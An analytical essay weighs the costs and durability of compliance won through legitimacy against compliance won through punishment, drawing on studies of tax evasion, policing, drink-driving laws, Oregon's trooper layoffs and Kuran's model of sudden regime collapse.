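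However, responsive regulation may make enforcement less neutral. Officials consider how critical a taxpayer is of her own conduct and whether she is willing to make amends. Two people who hid the same amount may get different penalties because one apologised more convincingly. Braithwaite accepts that fixed rules produce more consistent and impartial results, but thinks they can also produce consistently unreasonable decisions.

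Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia and elsewhere have adapted the Australian model, which shows that officials find it attractive but not that people pay more tax under it. The studies Braithwaite introduces mostly examine how people understand their obligations and how hard it is to change a tax office's habits. They don't compare tax receipts with and without the model, so the case for escalating gradually rests mainly on the theory and on evidence about its parts.

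### The spiral of harsher enforcement

Tyler warns that governments that start with punishment may find it hard to change course. Leaders tend to overestimate what force can do. Their sanctions alienate the public and achieve less than they expected. People then trust them less, so asking for cooperation no longer seems realistic. Leaders respond with harsher penalties, partly because these cost less than the surveillance needed to catch more offenders. The harsher penalties do little to increase compliance, but they reduce trust further.

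Tyler argues that this spiral occurs but presents no data on it. Some parts of it have support. Longer sentences add little deterrence, and Schmelz found that people who distrust the government react worse to compulsion, though she did not show that compulsion had caused their distrust. Nobody in this literature has followed governments through repeated rounds of harsher enforcement and falling trust.

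It would be difficult to measure whether harsher enforcement reduces trust and lower trust then leads to even harsher enforcement, because rising crime could cause both changes even if the penalties did no harm. Researchers would need to find cases where enforcement became harsher for reasons unrelated to crime or trust, such as a court ruling, then check whether trust fell and whether the government became harsher still.

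Opposition to compulsion doesn't always keep growing. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed the same 2,018 Germans three times in 2020 and 2021. Opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29% to 43% and then fell to 32%. This shows that resistance to the idea of a mandate could soften within months, but it doesn't test Tyler's spiral, because Germany had not introduced a general mandate. Seat-belt laws and smoking bans also became routine in many countries without an obvious cycle of repression.

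In the same panel, only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5% consistently opposed a mandate. Three-quarters of those who consistently opposed one had said at least once that they would get vaccinated voluntarily. A mandate at the start might have turned some of them into lasting opponents of vaccination.

### When each effect appears

Crowding out is most likely to matter when many people would comply willingly but have not yet done so. By the summer of 2021, most willing Germans had been vaccinated. Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate at that point would have won over about as many of the remaining people as it put off. The same mandate could have done much more damage to goodwill a few months earlier.

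Introducing a penalty also carries risks that raising an existing one may not. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. Drivers already knew the offence had a price, so the increase could hardly have introduced that idea. The day-care fine, by contrast, set a small price where there had been none. Fines have backfired most clearly in that situation, but the Asnières study suggests that even then a government can avoid the problem by consulting people and keeping a stronger sanction in reserve.

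Studies of attitudes suggest that people accept enforcement when they trust the government, feel fairly treated and believe in the rule. Sanctions do more harm when people think the government is treating them as suspects, restricting a personal choice or punishing them unfairly. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and hypothetical situations, so it is less certain that the same conditions determine whether people actually obey.

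Culture may matter less than the German results suggest. Feldman and his colleagues surveyed 716 law students in the Netherlands, the United States, Israel and China, and found no significant differences between countries in how obliged the students felt to obey the law. But law students are an unusual group, and feeling obliged to obey is not the same as accepting compulsion.

Feldman's 2025 book does not settle the debate. He thinks penalties may be more likely than rewards to undermine voluntary behaviour, but regards the evidence on rewards as limited. He also argues that a fine is more than a price because it can bring stigma, a damaged reputation or a criminal record. A company director convicted of tax fraud risks all three, unlike a parent who pays $2.70 for being late. Feldman doubts that anyone can predict whether an inner motive will work better than an external one without collecting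 data on the particular situation. A government considering a new fine would therefore do well to try it in a few places first and keep measuring compliance after the fine ends.

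## What each kind of compliance costs the ruler

A government that people obey willingly can employ fewer inspectors and punish fewer offenders. Levi and colleagues argue that legitimacy reduces "the transaction costs of governing". But a ruler also has to pay for whatever makes people think he is entitled to obedience, so legitimacy is the cheaper method only if it saves more than he spends on it.

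### How much a sense of duty saves

A felt duty to obey can go into Becker's formula, so that a person breaks a rule when

*gain* > *p* × *s* + *d*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *s* is its severity, and *d* is the strength of her duty, measured as the largest gain she would pass up if she were sure of getting away with it.

Suppose people's gains from breaking a rule range evenly from 0 to 100, and punishment means a loss of 200 for an offender. If the ruler wants 90% of people to comply, expected punishment and sense of duty together must offset gains of up to 90. If nobody feels any duty, the probability of punishment, *p*, has to be 0.45 (0.45 × 200 = 90). If everyone feels a duty worth 40, expected punishment only has to offset the remaining 50, so *p* can fall to 0.25.

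Suppose also that monitoring costs the ruler 100 × *p* per person and that each punishment costs him 400. In both cases, one person in ten breaks the rule.

| | No felt duty | Felt duty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment needed | 45% | 25% |
| Monitoring, per head | 45 | 25 |
| Punishments per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of punishment, per head | 18 | 10 |
| Total, per head | 63 | 35 |

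The duty saves the ruler 28 per person, so legitimacy is cheaper only if creating it costs less than that. At this level of compliance, each point of duty saves him 0.70, so a duty of 20 would save only 14. Without any enforcement, a duty of 20 would lead a fifth of people to comply, which is about the share of German church members who paid an unenforced tax in full.

These numbers are invented, but the model helps identify what the cost claim assumes, such as that everyone feels the same duty. If only people with gains below 40 felt it, the ruler would save nothing. Those people would obey at the 45% chance of punishment even without that duty, and he would still need the 45% to restrain people with gains of 80 or 90. So a government that most people respect still can't cut enforcement much if the people most tempted to break the rule don't respect it.

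In the model, certainty and severity of punishment are also interchangeable. If the ruler doubled the punishment to 400, he could reach 90% compliance with no duty at all and a 22.5% chance of punishment. Even if each of the harsher punishments cost him 800, his total would be 40.5, not far above the 35 he would pay with duty. Research on long sentences suggests that real offenders wouldn't respond this well, so he probably wouldn't get this saving in practice. A ruler who expected that saving would see little reason to pay for legitimacy.

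If enforcement crowds out duty, duty no longer stays at 40 as the ruler watches people more closely. Suppose each percentage point added to the chance of punishment reduces duty by 0.8 points. The ruler would then need a chance of about 42%, which would leave less than 7 of the 40 points. His total cost would be 58 a head, so the population's strong initial sense of duty would save him less than 5 a head. If enforcement instead strengthened duty, as it might by reassuring people that others will comply, he would save more than 28 a head.

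The comparison also depends on whose costs we count. Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) counts the suffering of prisoners and their families as a cost of punishment, separate from the cost to the budget. A ruler who doesn't care about that suffering will leave it out. If only 100 of the 400 comes from his treasury, his totals fall to 49.5 and 27.5, and duty saves him 22. Fines reduce his costs further and may even bring in money. So legitimacy may cost society less than punishment without costing the ruler less.

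### What a ruler pays to earn legitimacy

Public services are the most visible expense of building legitimacy. Levi and colleagues expect people to defer to a government that makes serious efforts to provide things like drinkable water, roads and electricity. But not all of this spending is a cost of legitimacy. A ruler who would have built a road anyway, to move his army or to get crops to market, spends nothing extra to gain the villagers' gratitude.

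Honest administration also costs money, since badly paid officials have more reason to take bribes. Higher salaries may not be enough to stop them. Levi and colleagues cite research suggesting that when officials earn more, their relatives expect more from them, and tax officers may take even larger bribes to meet those expectations.

A ruler can also earn trust by making it harder for himself to break his promises, for example by letting a parliament control the budget or holding elections that might remove him. He gives up power by doing this, and if he had expected to rule for life, that power could be worth more to him than all the money he saves on police.

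Sharing decisions is a milder version of the same sacrifice. Tyler acknowledges that police leaders often think they know best how to police, so they see consulting the public as a sacrifice. It is one only if they are right, and residents may know things about their own streets that the police don't.

Training and courtesy require few resources by comparison. Fourteen officers took the 40-hour course in the three-city policing trial, a total of 560 hours of police time. The scripted breath test in Queensland took about a minute longer than the ordinary one, or roughly 17 extra hours for every 1,000 drivers. Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, argue that fairness differs from pay because it "is not finite". Treating one employee fairly doesn't leave less fairness for the next, though it does use some of a limited supply of time.

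The largest cost of legitimacy may be the policies that a ruler has to give up. Suppose he wants a levy worth 30 a head that his subjects consider unjust, and that dropping it would create the duty of 40. Ruling with the duty would cost him 35 plus the lost 30, or 65, so he would do slightly better to keep the levy and rule by fear for 63. Tyler makes a similar point in calling deterrence a "default system", which authorities can use when they don't want to bring their policies into line with what the community thinks is right. Legitimacy therefore costs least for rulers whose preferred policies already match those of their subjects.

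People who think the police are entitled to their help report crimes and identify offenders, which makes monitoring cheaper. If their tips cut the cost of monitoring by a fifth, the total with duty would fall from 35 to 30.

### A threat that works is seldom carried out

A ruler without legitimacy can do better than 63 a head. At that cost, a tenth of the population still breaks the rule, and he has to pay to punish them. If he raises the chance of punishment from 45% to 50%, the expected punishment is 100 and nobody gains enough to risk it. Monitoring now costs 50, but he has nobody to punish, so his total falls by 13 to 50. With a duty of 40, full compliance would cost him 30, so the duty would save him 20 a head instead of 28.

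In this model, ruling by fear costs the most, about 78 a head, when the chance of punishment is 31% and more than a third of people break the rule. Kleiman argues more generally that total punishment tends to rise and then fall as enforcement gets stricter. A very lenient ruler punishes few people because he rarely enforces the rules, and a very strict one punishes few because most people obey. Comparing a legitimate government with a coercive one near the cost peak therefore exaggerates how much legitimacy saves.

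Most enforcers have a fixed capacity, so the chance that they punish any one offender falls as the number of offenders rises. The discussion so far has assumed that the ruler can choose this chance directly. Kleiman illustrates the effect of fixed capacity with 1,000 commuters who care only about money. Each can pay $10 to park legally or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. A single attendant can write at most 100 tickets a day.

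If all 1,000 drivers park illegally, each has a 10% chance of a $30 ticket. The expected cost is $3, less than the $10 parking fee, so they all carry on. If only 200 park illegally, the chance is 50% and the expected cost is $15, so they would be better off paying the fee. At 300 illegal parkers, the expected cost equals the fee. Above that number illegal parking sustains itself, and below it illegal parking dies out. Once it has died out, the attendant writes no tickets, whereas he writes 100 a day without changing anything when everyone parks illegally.

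The town of 100 taxpayers could also settle into either of two states, but its conditional payers have a sense of fairness, which the commuters lack. Other people's behaviour matters to the commuters only because each offender is less likely to be punished when many people offend.

The city could end widespread illegal parking by hiring enough attendants to write at least 334 tickets a day, which would make legal parking the cheaper choice even when everyone is breaking the rule. It could let the extra attendants go once people had adjusted. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows that the authorities may be able to achieve the same result with less punishment by concentrating it.

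The attendant could announce, for example, that he will ticket only commuters on a list of 250 number plates. Each of them now faces a 40% chance of a ticket, at an expected cost of $12, so they start paying. He then adds another 250 plates but keeps the first group at the top of the list, so anyone in it who parks illegally again is certain to get a ticket. None of them do, so he has all 100 tickets free for the second group. After four rounds, all 1,000 commuters are paying, without the city hiring another attendant.

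In theory, an authority can secure compliance just by announcing in advance whom it will punish first. Kleiman describes a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob must each pay $10 to comply or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of the penalty, an expected cost of $7.50, so both break it and one is punished every round. If the authority announces that it will punish Al when both offend, Al complies to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would then be the only offender, so he complies too, and the authority never punishes anyone.

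*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) reaches a similar result for people deciding whether to settle what a government claims they owe. When the government spreads a few audits across everyone, either most people settle or few do, depending on what they expect others to do. When it audits people in order of priority, only the outcome in which most people settle is possible.

This depends on people knowing about the threat and believing it. Kleiman and Kilmer add that concentration works better when warnings come first. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, describes programmes built on this principle, in which the authorities advertise their strategy and personally warn the people they are targeting. Kleiman points to the HOPE probation programme and a drug crackdown in High Point that involved few arrests as signs that the idea is practical.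 That alone does not show that either was cheaper than earning people's respect.

The best evidence on how much a ruler saves by concentrating enforcement on repeat offenders comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency inspects repeat offenders more often and fines them more heavily. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modelled how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner technology under this system. They estimate that without the escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its present level, fines would have to be more than six times as high. These estimates come from a model, not an experiment, but the saving is so large that it could still exist even if they were off by a fair amount.

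Even when the threat of a ticket deters everyone, the city has to keep paying the attendant, because the commuters would notice if he left. Establishing such a threat can also mean punishing more people at first. Kleiman warns that punishments rise under a stricter policy until offenders notice the change, which takes time. An official who judged the policy after a week might abandon it just before it began to work.

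Real offenders are also more impulsive and worse informed than the commuters, and may keep offending after it has stopped benefiting them. The United States held about 300,000 prisoners in the mid-1970s and more than two million when Kleiman wrote, at a cost of around $50 billion a year. Crime was still about twice as common as in the 1950s and early 1960s. The sevenfold increase in prisoners had not made the threat of punishment so convincing that nobody needed to carry it out. Kleiman argues that this was because most offences went undetected or nearly unpunished, while a few offenders got very long sentences more or less at random.

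Concentrating punishment may also reduce a government's legitimacy. A driver who gets a ticket because her plate is on a list, while the car beside hers gets none, has good reason to think the attendant isn't neutral. Targeting repeat offenders first, as the EPA does, is much easier to defend than choosing by number plate.

Legitimacy can in turn make a cheap threat work. Suppose 701 of the 1,000 commuters come to feel that they ought to pay and do so whatever the risk. Even if the other 299 all park illegally, each faces an expected cost of just over $10, so they pay as well. The bad state has disappeared without any extra tickets. If only 600 feel this way, the other 400 can still sustain the bad state, because each faces an expected cost of only $7.50 when they all park illegally. A small loss of legitimacy could therefore be very expensive for a government close to the point where the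 bad state becomes possible, but might have little effect on one far from it.

### Making the enforcers obey

A ruler who relies on punishment also has to get police officers and inspectors to follow his orders. Suppose a fifth of the offenders they catch get off with a small bribe. To keep the real chance of punishment at 45%, the ruler has to catch 56% of offenders, which adds about 11 a head to the cost of ruling by fear alone. With a duty of 40, the same corruption adds about 6. He could hire supervisors to watch the inspectors, but they would need watching too. He also can't assume that the police are loyal to him. *Voting with Their Guns*, a study of the politics of police violence, questions the common assumption that the police always side with the politicians in office.

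Tyler, Callahan and Frost studied what makes enforcers follow rules. They gave anonymous questionnaires to 209 American law enforcement officers, from a federal agency and a big-city police department, and to 210 US soldiers serving in Iraq. Respondents said how often they followed rules, including when nobody would know. They also said whether they thought they ought to obey their organisation, whether they shared its values, and how much good or bad conduct affected their pay and prospects. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each factor predicts the behaviour when the others are held constant. Asterisks mark significant coefficients.

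| | Legitimacy | Shared values | Rewards and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers: following organisational rules | 0.28* | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Officers: deferring to policies willingly | 0.34* | 0.24* | −0.02 |
| Soldiers: following organisational rules | 0.55* | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Soldiers: deferring to policies willingly | 0.56* | 0.15* | 0.18* |

Tyler and colleagues conclude that appealing to enforcers' values is more effective than relying on rewards and sanctions, and that it saves organisations the expense of surveillance. The first claim rests on an uneven comparison. To measure the effect of sanctions, they asked how much it would hurt to be caught breaking a rule but not how likely that was, although certainty is the best-supported part of deterrence. Their measure of legitimacy included whether people should follow rules they think are wrong, and one of the behaviours they were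 trying to explain was following rules "without questioning them", so some of the correlation between legitimacy and compliance may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

The study has other limits, most of which Tyler and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents reported their own behaviour at a single point in time, and supervisors and colleagues recruited them, so they may have been unusually loyal. The questionnaire also didn't separate rules about the job from rules about how to treat civilians. That distinction matters because a soldier who always reports for duty on time may still abuse prisoners.

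Still, if enforcers do respond to legitimacy, a ruler may not need to earn it from everyone. Fair procedures at work predicted belief in legitimacy among both officers and soldiers, while their pay did not. A ruler could treat his police fairly and everyone else harshly. If there is one enforcer for every 100 subjects and winning over each enforcer costs 500, the cost is only 5 per subject. Levi and colleagues' argument about the cost of coercion is weaker against a government like this, because the ruler saves on supervising enforcers without making concessions to the public.

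### Comparisons of actual costs

None of these studies compares the full costs of legitimacy and punishment. Levi and colleagues state the cost claim clearly, but their African survey didn't cover government spending. Tyler's 2024 review concludes that other approaches are at least as powerful as deterrence and "have lower costs", on the grounds that internally motivated people don't need watching, but it gives no figures for either side. In his 2009 lecture, Tyler complained that deterrence research doesn't compare the gains and costs of different policies. His criticism is fair, and it applies equally to research on legitimacy.

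The tax letters come closest to a comparison at equal cost, because a threat and a moral appeal cost the same to print and post. Threats did better. But the mailing cost leaves out nearly everything that makes either letter work, since a threat depends on auditors the government already pays and an appeal depends on whatever reputation the government has already earned.

In the three-city policing trial, both groups of officers patrolled for similar amounts of time, but the trained officers made far fewer arrests, with no sign of more crime. Fairer policing may well have been cheaper, once we count the court and jail costs of the extra arrests. But perceived legitimacy didn't measurably rise, so the trial is evidence that fair treatment can save money, not that legitimacy does. The pollution study compares two ways of threatening people and doesn't test compliance out of duty.

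Kleiman thought a complete account of the costs of crime and crime control was "absurdly beyond all capacities", since it would have to include things like what people spend on avoiding crime and the jobs that disappear from dangerous neighbourhoods. It seems feasible to make a narrower comparison of what two tax offices spend to collect the same amount from similar people. Researchers would have to assign the offices their methods at random, because governments that can earn legitimacy cheaply are also more likely to have tried. Comparing the budgets of existing governments would therefore make legitimacy look cheaper than it would be for a ruler who has so far relied on fear.

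## How long each kind of compliance lasts

A ruler may benefit from spending more on legitimacy than he would on punishment if people then obey for longer. But "lasting" can mean that people keep complying after enforcement stops, that they keep supporting an authority after it makes a decision they hate, or that the regime stays in power for a long time. These don't always occur together, since a government can fall to a coup in a country where nearly everyone pays their taxes.

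Tyler is mostly concerned with compliance after enforcement stops. He argues that an authority with enough power and surveillance can get people to comply immediately, but has to keep up the pressure indefinitely because it isn't building legitimacy. In his 2009 lecture, he gives the example of child custody and support orders, which parents have to follow for years, though people often stop obeying a judge's order once they leave the courtroom.

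We can make a rough prediction with the model in which people break a rule when their gain exceeds *p* × *s* + *d*. Both of the ruler's options started with 90% compliance. If he dismissed all his inspectors and everyone knew it, compliance would fall to zero where nobody felt any duty and to 40% where everyone felt a duty worth 40. Legitimacy would therefore preserve less than half of the original compliance.

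People may also take time to notice that inspections have stopped. If their estimate of the chance of punishment halves every six months, then after a year 22.5% would still comply without a sense of duty, and 52.5% with one. How long deterrence lasts therefore depends on how quickly people learn the real risk, and they can learn that a threat is weak even while it is still in force.

### Threats that wear off

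Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 is the best-known case of a deterrent that weakened although the law stayed the same. The Act made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Police could demand a breath test from drivers who had an accident, broke a traffic law or gave them reason to suspect drinking. The most feared penalty, losing one's licence for a year, had existed since 1962, so the Act made punishment more certain but not more severe.

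Ross (1981) reports in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967, when the Act took effect. The drop during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking, was small and not statistically significant. The share of drivers who admitted to combining drinking and driving fell from 60% to 48%. Alcohol sales and the number of miles driven didn't change, so people were apparently drinking as much as before, but more of them were walking to the pub.

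The effect then faded. Before the Act, 32% of drivers killed in crashes were over the new limit. The figure fell to 20% in 1968, but was back to 33% by 1973 and reached 38% in 1975. Enforcement increased in the early years of this rebound, with police breath tests rising from about 3,000 a month in 1967 to 7,000 or 8,000 by early 1971.

Ross thinks drivers greatly overestimated the risk of being caught at first. The government spent £350,000 on publicity, and critics kept the Act in the news for years with stories about its loopholes. One was the "hipflask" defence, in which a driver drank more after an accident, supposedly to calm his nerves, so that nobody could tell how much he had drunk before it. But in 1970 the police gave only about one breath test for every two million miles driven. Drivers who kept driving after drinking gradually found that nothing happened to them, so their estimate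 of the risk fell closer to the actual risk, even though the actual risk was rising.

Ross admits that this explanation is speculative, because hardly anyone had measured how drivers perceived the risk. It also doesn't explain why the share of killed drivers who were over the limit rose from 32% to 38%, since learning that the risk was low should at most have returned drink-driving to its old level. Other changes in drinking or driving were probably making the problem worse, so the Act may still have been preventing some deaths in 1975.

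Snortum (1990), in *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, found circumstantial evidence that some combination of legal threat, public education and moral persuasion substantially improved compliance during the 1970s and 1980s. The law may have helped convince drivers that drink-driving was wrong even after it no longer frightened them. But Snortum could not establish the cause, and much of the improvement seems to have come after 1976, judging by the figures for killed drivers.

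Drink-driving laws elsewhere have followed a similar course. In a later review, *Social Control Through Deterrence*, Ross (1984) found that efforts to make punishment seem more certain often reduced drink-driving at first, but that it returned to its earlier level within several months or a few years.

Slow learning can also work in the authorities' favour, because offenders may not realise that a crackdown is over. Lawrence Sherman looked for this effect in 18 case studies of police crackdowns. Fifteen had an initial deterrent effect, but in most of the long ones the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the extra police were still there. But in five cases deterrence continued well after the crackdown ended, and in two of these it lasted longer than the crackdown. Sherman suggested that police run short crackdowns and move them from place to place, leaving each place before the effect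 fades and benefiting from the fear that remains.

A large experiment with foot patrols in violent parts of Philadelphia gave mixed support to his idea. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) reports that the deterrent effect decayed during the experiment on beats patrolled for 22 weeks, but not on those patrolled for 12. This supports keeping crackdowns short. But none of the beats showed any residual deterrence after the officers left. If that is typical, moving patrols around would still avoid wasting officers where people have got used to them, but the police couldn't count on deterrence continuing after a patrol leaves.

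### Fewer troopers in Oregon

When a crackdown ends, enforcement only returns to its normal level. Cutting enforcement below that level is a better test of how much everyday compliance depends on it. Oregon did this in February 2003, when it laid off about a third of its highway troopers because voters had rejected an income tax increase. The state chose whom to dismiss by seniority, and it made the cuts because it was short of money rather than because of any change in how people drove.

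DeAngelo and Hansen's *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (2014) found that deaths and injuries rose significantly after the layoffs. Their 2008 draft gives monthly averages for highways and freeways in dry conditions over the three years before and after.

| Monthly average | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Troopers | 357 | 243 |
| Traffic citations | 7,369 | 5,450 |
| Deaths | 11.9 | 14.2 |
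| Visible injuries | 164 | 184 |

Deaths rose by about 19% while the distance people drove barely changed. The increase in injuries was largest in summer, when traffic is fastest, which suggests that people were speeding more. Having fewer troopers could also have delayed help for crash victims, which might turn some injuries into deaths but wouldn't cause more people to be injured. Oregon also raised its maximum fines by 15% that September, so the layoffs may have done slightly more damage than these figures suggest.

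Drivers seem to have responded to the layoffs within months, whereas British drivers took several years to lose their fear of the breathalyser. Publicity may explain the difference. British newspapers had made a weak threat look stronger, but those covering the layoffs reported that the threat was about to weaken. Drivers could also see that there were fewer patrol cars.

The Oregon figures show that some compliance disappears quickly when enforcement is cut. They don't show how much would survive without any enforcement, because two-thirds of the troopers were still on the road. Most drivers presumably drove much as before, but they could have done so out of duty, habit, concern for their own safety or fear of the remaining troopers. DeAngelo and Hansen also estimate that 2,302 fewer people would have died between 1979 and 2005 if Oregon had kept as many state police as it had in 1979. This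 estimate extrapolates much further than the comparison before and after the layoffs, so it deserves less confidence.

To find out whether legitimacy makes compliance outlast enforcement, researchers would need to compare cuts like Oregon's in places where people accept the authority of the police and places where they don't. None of the studies here does this. The closest evidence is probably from the German church tax, which about a fifth of members paid in full. But the church had never enforced the tax, so this case can't show whether people keep complying after enforcement ends.

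Legitimacy also has to be maintained. Tyler writes that authorities gain and retain it through fair treatment, so they have to keep treating people fairly. A ruler with a loyal population may be able to dismiss some inspectors, but he can't let the rest start taking bribes. In this respect, legitimacy differs less from deterrence than Tyler's phrase "maintained indefinitely" suggests.

### Support that survives unpopular decisions

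An authority is most likely to need people's goodwill when it has just disappointed them. In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which depends on satisfaction with what an authority does, from diffuse support, a more general attachment to the authority. He described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that helps people accept decisions they oppose. A litigant with only specific support for a court turns against it when she loses her case, whereas one with diffuse support pays the damages even though she thinks the judge was wrong.

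Courts are a good place to test this because they can't win people over with tax cuts or new roads. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence surveyed Americans in early 2001, soon after the Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount and so settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. Comparing their results with earlier surveys, they found no sign that the ruling had seriously damaged the Court's legitimacy. People who already supported the Court were more likely to think it had decided the case on legal grounds. Their existing loyalty affected how they saw the ruling, which would help to renew that loyalty.

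The case is less conclusive than it looks, however, because about half of voters had wanted Bush to win. If his supporters came to like the Court more and his opponents came to like it less, average support could stay the same without anyone having put up with a decision they disliked. Gibson and his colleagues also measured attitudes rather than compliance. Someone who wouldn't abolish a court for making a lot of unpopular decisions may still ignore one of its rulings.

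The Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, was a harder test because most Americans opposed it. Gibson concluded in *Losing Legitimacy* (2024) that the ruling had reduced the Court's legitimacy, contrary to what he and others had come to expect. Goodwill can evidently survive some unpopular decisions, but a sufficiently important one can reduce it. Nobody has established how many such decisions an institution can withstand, or how long its support takes to recover.

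### Ten years of evasion after the poll tax

Britain's poll tax is better evidence about behaviour, since researchers can measure how much people failed to pay. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced it in England and Wales in 1990 to replace a local tax on property. Each council charged nearly every adult the same amount, so a cleaner owed as much as a millionaire in the same town. Many people thought this was unfair, and large numbers refused to pay. The government went back to a property-based tax in 1993.

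*Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2019) followed 346 councils from 1980 to 2009. It measured evasion as the share of tax due that a council failed to collect. Evasion averaged just under 3% before the poll tax and between 10% and 15% during it. In the first two years of the new property tax, evasion was still 6.3%, more than twice its level before the poll tax.

After adjusting for differences such as income, the number of renters and political control, councils where poll tax evasion was above the median had looked almost the same in the 1980s as those where it was below. But after the poll tax ended, evasion remained significantly higher until 2002 in the councils where it had been worse. Across all councils, the episode cost about £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it after the government had abolished the tax.

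Besley and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which people pay from fear, from conscience and for the sake of their reputation. Evading tax is shameful when nearly everyone pays. It becomes less so when many people evade, because an evader no longer stands out as unusually selfish. Last year's evasion therefore encourages this year's. After the unfair tax has gone, evasion in year *t* is

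normal evasion + initial jump × *λ*^*t*

where *λ* is the share of the excess that carries over from one year to the next. If people didn't care about their reputation, *λ* would be zero and evasion would return to normal at once.

Suppose normal evasion is 3% and *λ* is 0.7. A council where the poll tax added 10 points would have 10% evasion after one year, 4.7% after five and 3.3% after ten. A council where it added 5 points would have 6.5%, 3.8% and 3.1% in the same years. The gap between them would shrink every year and become negligible after about a decade, which is roughly what happened.

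One rival explanation is that some councils were bad at collecting tax and slowly got better. If so, they should have had the same trouble with taxes on business premises, which they also collected, but Besley and colleagues found no such pattern. They also found that Labour councils, which had disliked Thatcher's tax and might have enforced it half-heartedly, did not account for the results.

Another of their checks is less convincing. They measured how strictly councils enforced the tax and found that evasion was lower when a council's enforcement was stricter, with a correlation of −0.61. They take this as a sign that tighter enforcement did not reduce evasion in the worst-affected councils, but we would expect a negative correlation if it had.

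Their data also don't rule out a change in what people thought they could get away with. Someone who refused to pay the poll tax for three years, and received only a few threatening letters, would have learned how weak the council's threats were. She might go on evading its replacement for that reason, even if she thought the new tax was fair. This resembles the information explanation for the day-care fines. The comparison with business taxes can't rule out this possibility, because firms had not learned the same lesson. Besley and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of people's motives.

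Under either explanation, the poll tax shows that willing compliance can end quickly. Britain was a stable democracy with very low evasion, yet a single unpopular tax more than tripled evasion almost immediately. Compliance took years to recover after the government went back to the old kind of tax. Decades of compliance didn't make people accept a tax they considered unjust, but they did help the government eventually recover most of what it had lost.

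### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

Lost legitimacy might also make people less willing to cooperate with the police. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. A local newspaper published the story the following February. Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk (2016) examined emergency calls before and after publication. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than they otherwise would have, that the decline lasted more than a year, and that it was greatest in Black neighbourhoods.

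Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in 2020 and found that the result depended heavily on the last week, 47 weeks after the story, when calls were unusually low. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls. He also compared the weeks just before and after the story and found no drop in any type of neighbourhood. Desmond and his colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply.

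Zoorob's criticism is serious because a finding about more than a year of behaviour shouldn't depend on one week of data. But his result doesn't establish that the beating had no effect. People might lose trust gradually as a story spreads and officers go on trial, which a comparison of the weeks around publication would miss. The Milwaukee finding is therefore best treated as unresolved.

A newer study has a better way to tell whether people are reporting less or just have less to report. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Desmond Ang and colleagues (2025) compared emergency calls with gunshots detected by acoustic sensors in several American cities. If sensors still detect 100 gunshots but residents' reports fall from 30 to 15, less shooting can't explain the fall. The ratio of calls to gunshots fell sharply after a Minneapolis police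 officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and it stayed low.

This is stronger evidence that police violence can reduce cooperation for some time, but 2020 was an unusual year. People set off many fireworks that summer, which could have caused false readings from some sensors, and the pandemic had changed people's routines. The study also can't show whether residents had stopped believing the police were entitled to their help or were afraid of what officers would do when they arrived. People who no longer call the police may also continue to obey the law.

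### Regimes that fall without warning

Regimes that rely on fear can last for decades and then disappear within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. People who hate a government may pretend to support it because opposing it is dangerous. Each person will oppose it openly only if enough others do so first, because joining a larger crowd is safer. Nobody knows how many others are pretending, so even the opposition may think the regime is secure.

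Suppose a village has ten people, of whom nine hate the regime and one is loyal to it. One of the nine protests whatever the others do. Two would each join if they saw two people protesting, and the other six would join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively. With only one protester, nobody else joins, and the village looks quiet. Then an official insults one of the two people who were waiting for two protesters, and she becomes willing to join after seeing just one. Now there are two protesters, so the other person who was waiting for two joins as well. That makes three, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all nine are protesting.

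The villagers' opinion of the regime has hardly changed. A small change in one person's courage was enough, and nobody could have predicted the result without knowing everyone's private limit. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it.

Levi's conditional taxpayers and Kuran's villagers both watch what others do. The taxpayers do so out of a sense of fairness, while the villagers keep quiet because it is dangerous to speak out alone. A government might mistake the villagers' silence for consent.

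Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tried to measure this kind of pretence in China. When they asked people directly, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party. They also used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement, and researchers estimate support for it from the difference in the average number. By this method, support was between 50% and 70%.

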